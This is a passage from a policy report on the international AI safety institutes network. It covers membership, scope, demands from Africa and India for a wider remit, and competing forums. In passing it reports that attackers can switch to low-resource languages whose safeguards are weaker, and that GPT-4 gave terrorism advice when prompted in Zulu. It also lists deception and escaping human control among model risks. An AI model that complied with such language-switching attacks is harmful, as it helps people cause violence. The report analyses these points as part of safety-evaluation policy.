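The new name mostly described what the network was already doing, since members had said in all three exercises that they cared more about testing methods than scores. But the stated purpose narrowed. At the launch, members had also discussed AI-generated content and risk assessments for advanced systems, and neither is among the eight points of 2026 or the subjects of the July guidance.

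The tests moved in the other direction, from maths, reading and general performance in several languages in the pilot to privacy, crime and fraud in later exercises. The network could go further and test a loan system or a medical chatbot. This would still be measurement, so the new name does not prevent it, and the rules about clear aims, realistic conditions and human checks would apply there too. But members would have to choose to spend their time on it, and their written guidance so far concentrates on models' capabilities.

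### Open methods and the security objection

Much of the network's joint work is now public, including the prompts from the language exercise, which Singapore put on its free testing platform. For this kind of work, the worry about weak cybersecurity is a poor reason to keep a country out, because a new member could not leak material that anyone can already download.

The worry is still reasonable for dangerous material. Canada's innovation department, ISED, argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. But according to AISI's summary of the advice, they should withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons or cyberattacks and ways to defeat a model's safeguards.

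Adding languages makes this harder. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that tests on weapons and advanced cyberattacks are concentrated in English. An attacker can switch to whichever language has the weakest safeguards. Finding these gaps requires people who are both fluent in the language and expert in the weapon or type of attack. Every extra translator or translation service increases the risk that the test questions will leak, and export control laws may limit who can see them.

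The industry body thinks AI safety institutes are well placed to do this work because they can bring together local experts and provide secure facilities. This gives the network a reason to work with more countries for the sake of frontier safety, though it could start with the few people in each country who have passed security checks.

Open publication also reduces what a government gains by joining. An institute in Bangladesh or Nigeria can already use the network's guidance and translate its public prompts into Bengali or Hausa. But as a non-member, it has no guaranteed say in which languages and harms the next joint exercise covers.

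## Demands from Africa and India, and the competing forums (2025 to December 2026)

Kenya is a member of the network, but its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has criticised it. He spoke in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, a successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. According to the machine-made transcript in dig.watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Thigo said that the debate on AI safety had always excluded the Global South, and that Kenya was the only Global South country in the network. He said it was "not acceptable" to leave out most of the world's people, who often bear the brunt of AI's effects.

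Thigo had been much warmer at the launch in 2024. In New Delhi he was helping to open a different body, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, and he addressed his practical suggestions to it. They included regional branches, a yearly joint testing event and a Global South report on AI safety.

### The four gaps Thigo named

The first gap Thigo described was a shortage of people in the Global South trained in red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Researchers there also lack the computing power to run evaluations, and existing tests fit their languages and cultures badly. Finally, a handful of institutions control the benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Thigo said that "benchmarks are not neutral", because the people who write them decide which risks to measure and what counts as safe.

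Membership in the network helps with some of these gaps more than others. Kenyan testers gained practice by reviewing Kiswahili answers and writing fraud tasks. But the network has not promised its members any computing power, and it has already tested in Telugu without admitting India. Membership matters most for control of the benchmarks, although Kenya shares that control with nine other members.

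Thigo also wanted a much wider definition of safety that included bias, misinformation and damage to the environment and water supplies over the whole life of a model. He worried about Kenyans who turn to chatbots for emotional support. At a round table later that evening, summarised in dig.watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he also raised concerns about systems that make African institutions dependent on foreign suppliers, or that collect African data while the profits go elsewhere. He accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI, but thought the more immediate threats to Africa were to democracy, social harmony and people's control over their own lives.

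At the same round table Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, said that testers overlook such harms partly because databases of AI incidents record few African cases. A search for "Africa" leads to material about African Americans. The lack of records also means that nobody can say how common the harms are, and a government asking the network to study them would have little evidence to present.

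### Model risk and deployment risk

Orembo (2026) stated the demand for a wider remit most clearly, in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. Orembo distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks are abilities such as deceiving people, acting without human control and helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Deployment risks include discrimination, surveillance, language failures and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in another country, because the institutions and people around it differ.

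In New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of how this could happen. In her example, a health service in Malawi advises pregnant women through an AI system. A woman writes in her own language that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a health facility. The literal English translation is that she has thrown away water. A system tested mainly in English could miss the emergency.

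Testing the underlying model for help with weapons would not reveal this failure, but a test written with Malawian midwives probably would. No test of the model could show whether a nurse reads the urgent messages or whether the woman can get to a clinic. Orembo thinks the people who write safety rules often take such things for granted. They assume reliable electricity, working courts and a press strong enough to expose failures, but a company's published safety report achieves little where nobody can act on it.

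Real translation errors have been just as serious. Orembo cites a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which describes machines translating antibiotics as insecticides.

The two kinds of risk overlap more than Orembo's account suggests. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a brief for the Brookings Institution, point out that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Testers who worked only in English would have missed this dangerous ability. Orembo also describes the institutes' agenda as mainly weapons, cyberattacks, deception and loss of control, which leaves out the network's joint tests on privacy and fraud. Orembo's criticism is stronger on credit scoring and welfare decisions, which none of the joint exercises covered.

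### Would joining let a country test foreign models?

Orembo argues that countries outside the network miss the chance to test foreign AI systems, but Kenya's experience gives little support for this. Orembo also explains that the institutes' access depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies that build the models. Companies make these arrangements with individual institutes, such as the British one, and a country does not gain them by joining the network. In their first two joint exercises, members used models that anyone could download.

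More than a year after Kenya became a member, Thigo complained in New Delhi that many of his colleagues still had to evaluate models from the outside. Orembo writes that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

Testing for deployment risk often requires the finished product, such as a clinic's chatbot, rather than early access to an unreleased model. A government that buys the chatbot can make the right to test it part of the contract. Speakers at the New Delhi round table recommended this kind of purchasing rule, and thought governments had some bargaining power because companies wanted African customers. Okolo warned that suppliers were already pressing African governments to buy AI systems they often did not need.

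Early access matters more for model risk, because testers can find a dangerous ability before the model is released. A country without its own access agreement has to rely on the institutes that have one. It might hear of a problem sooner if it belonged to the network, but the network's founding documents do not require anyone to pass on a warning.

### How much can a testing body take on?

Adan and colleagues had already advised the network in 2024 to keep its remit narrow. A technical body that takes on every social harm may do none of its work well. Measuring how much water a data centre uses, which is on Thigo's list, is a job for hydrologists, and specialists in finding flaws in chatbots have little to add. Most of the institutes also had few staff when the network began.

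At the New Delhi launch, Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant, an IT services company, said people did not agree on what safety meant, which made it hard to know what to evaluate. At the same event, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft favoured careful tests designed with local communities, but said companies would need them for thousands of languages and probably millions of cultural settings. Testers would have to repeat them as systems changed.

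These are good arguments against an unlimited remit, but they do not rule out a somewhat wider one. For each proposed subject, members could ask whether a structured test of an AI system can measure the harm. Mistranslated medical advice would qualify, as would a credit-scoring system that rejects informal workers who repay their loans as reliably as other people. The lack of any way to appeal against the rejection would not qualify, because a court or regulator has to fix that.

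The network could publish a method for testing health chatbots and let local researchers apply it in their own languages, rather than run every test itself. Its July 2026 guidance already advises evaluators to imitate real use. Developing the method would still take staff away from work on weapons and cyberattacks, where models are improving quickly and few other bodies have the access to test them.

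### A shared African institute

In May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues proposed that the Africa AI Council form a regional body. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, had just set up the council. The council would first gather existing experts into a temporary working group, which could also represent the council at international meetings. A permanent task force would then check that AI systems in use met African safety standards and help governments build their own testing units. Since building national AI governance could take each country two years or more, pooling experts would be quicker and cheaper. Their brief described Africa as excluded from the network, although Kenya was a member, the only one from Africa.

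*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) went further and proposed a full African AI Safety Institute. The institute would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The paper also proposed tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years. The forum's jobs would include bargaining collectively with technology companies.

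Africa started from a low base. Segun and colleagues used an index of government and non-state activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and found evidence of any in only 11 of 41 African countries. Only Kenya had evidence in all three of the index's categories, government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state groups. Africa had less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

Orembo repeated the call for a regional institute in July 2026, this time through the African Union. The repeated call suggests that governments had not acted on the earlier proposals. Orembo also wanted civil society groups to have a central role, because they often see harms long before official reports record them.

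Another reason to involve them is that, according to Segun and colleagues, activists fear police and city authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe could use facial recognition against opponents. An institute that answered to African governments might struggle to investigate how those governments use AI, so it would need some protection from them.

The EU has a seat in the network as a regional body, and France has its own. On that precedent, a shared African Union institute could join the network instead of competing with it, and Kenya could keep its place. The continent would then have an institution with technical staff in the network, and the members would not have to admit dozens of separate governments.

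### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The group that Thigo helped launch in New Delhi consists of research and civil society organisations. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, the responsible AI centre at the engineering university IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries were unlikely to have a safety institute soon, and that local organisations could find risks that laboratory tests miss.

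Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to improve the reporting of incidents
- work to help governments set safety conditions when they buy AI
- research on evaluation methods, including ways to study effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI health information tools help doctors and other health workers

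The network's joint exercises have not covered three of these (jobs, gender and public purchasing). The group can also publish findings that embarrass a government without asking that government's permission. But it has no official standing with AI companies, and its founders have yet to show that they can pay for repeated testing in many languages. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate.

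The group also hoped to build on the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which the summit's hosts had announced the day before. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, said that major AI companies had promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks for performance in many languages. Usage data could be very useful for studying deployment risk, and might show, for example, how many Kenyans really do use chatbots for companionship. But Singh was still asking how companies would share the data and how anyone would check that they kept their promises.

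India obtained these promises as a summit host, without belonging to the network. A country with a large market can evidently get some cooperation from AI companies directly, though one with a smaller market, such as Malawi, would find it harder.

### The UN and China's new organisation

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states can take part without passing a technical test. An independent scientific panel advises the Dialogue. According to Orembo, the panel's preliminary report found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South and that systems behave least predictably in places with few resources. Okolo said in New Delhi that the panel had more African members than she had expected.

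In Geneva, a delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. The safety session spent more time on how to make national rules compatible than on what safety should mean. Orembo thought the Dialogue was a success but saw that it had limited capacity and too many competing agendas. The Dialogue can give the Global South's complaints a wide hearing, but other organizations will have to do the safety testing.

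China has set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 participating countries, including many members of BRICS. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, describes its purpose as dialogue and cooperation on AI governance. The organisation offers governments that feel shut out of Western institutions a formal place in a body led by one of the two leading AI powers. It could also become a channel to Chinese developers, which the network lacks. However, dialogue is no substitute for a testing programme, and countries that distrust China may doubt the organisation's findings, just as China might doubt the network's.

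The table compares these alternatives with the network as it stood in 2026.

| Alternative | What it could do that the network cannot | What the network can do that it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Shared African institute (proposed) | Set priorities for the continent; test systems made or used there | Draw on institutes that already have staff, methods and, in some cases, access to unreleased models |
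| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Investigate governments independently; study jobs, gender and public purchasing | Agree testing practice between governments |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Hear every government; assess evidence on all kinds of AI risk | Run the same test in several countries and publish the results |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Give members a formal place beside China | Bring together the American, British and EU testing bodies |

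A government can use more than one of these forums. Kenya belongs to the network, and Thigo has helped promote both the UN Dialogue and the Global South group.

### India's unfinished institute

India is the most obvious candidate for a new seat, but it did not yet have a fully working institute in autumn 2026. Official statements conflict on the institute's status. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced it in January 2025 as a hub with universities and companies as partners. According to an IndiaAI page, the government has established it, and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March 2026 as already working.

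Later statements were more cautious. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), a news agency report on a minister's written reply to parliament, said in July that the institute was still "being established". In October Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, spoke of its formal constitution as still to come, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

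The most likely explanation is that research has started before the institution exists. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, which reproduces a government press release, describes 13 projects at universities, start-ups and other organisations. The projects cover subjects such as bias, deepfake detection and algorithm auditing. The institute's planned tasks include testing AI systems and developing standards. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark.

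There appears to be no public record of India applying to join the network. AISI listed the same ten members in July 2026, without India, and nothing Indian officials said in October suggests a change. After the American and Chinese presidents met in September and agreed to hold talks on AI risks, Shrivastava said that India and other countries must take part in the consultations that lead to safety regulations. The network does not write regulations, so joining it would not meet that demand.

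India's government has also supported the UN. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said in Geneva that the Global Dialogue had to take place there, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He added that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take a meaningful part in AI governance. In October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued that if India waits, other countries will define what AI safety means for the developing world.

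India is willing to join some small groups, although it has stayed out of China's organisation. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) reports that India signed a US-led declaration on protecting AI technology and supply chains on 15 November 2026. Six of the other nine signatories belong to the network. The declaration proposes work on AI security and resilience, among other areas, but it is not an agreement to test models together. India's absence from the network may therefore have more to do with its unfinished institute, and its greater interest in rules than in measurement, than with any reluctance to work with the network's members.
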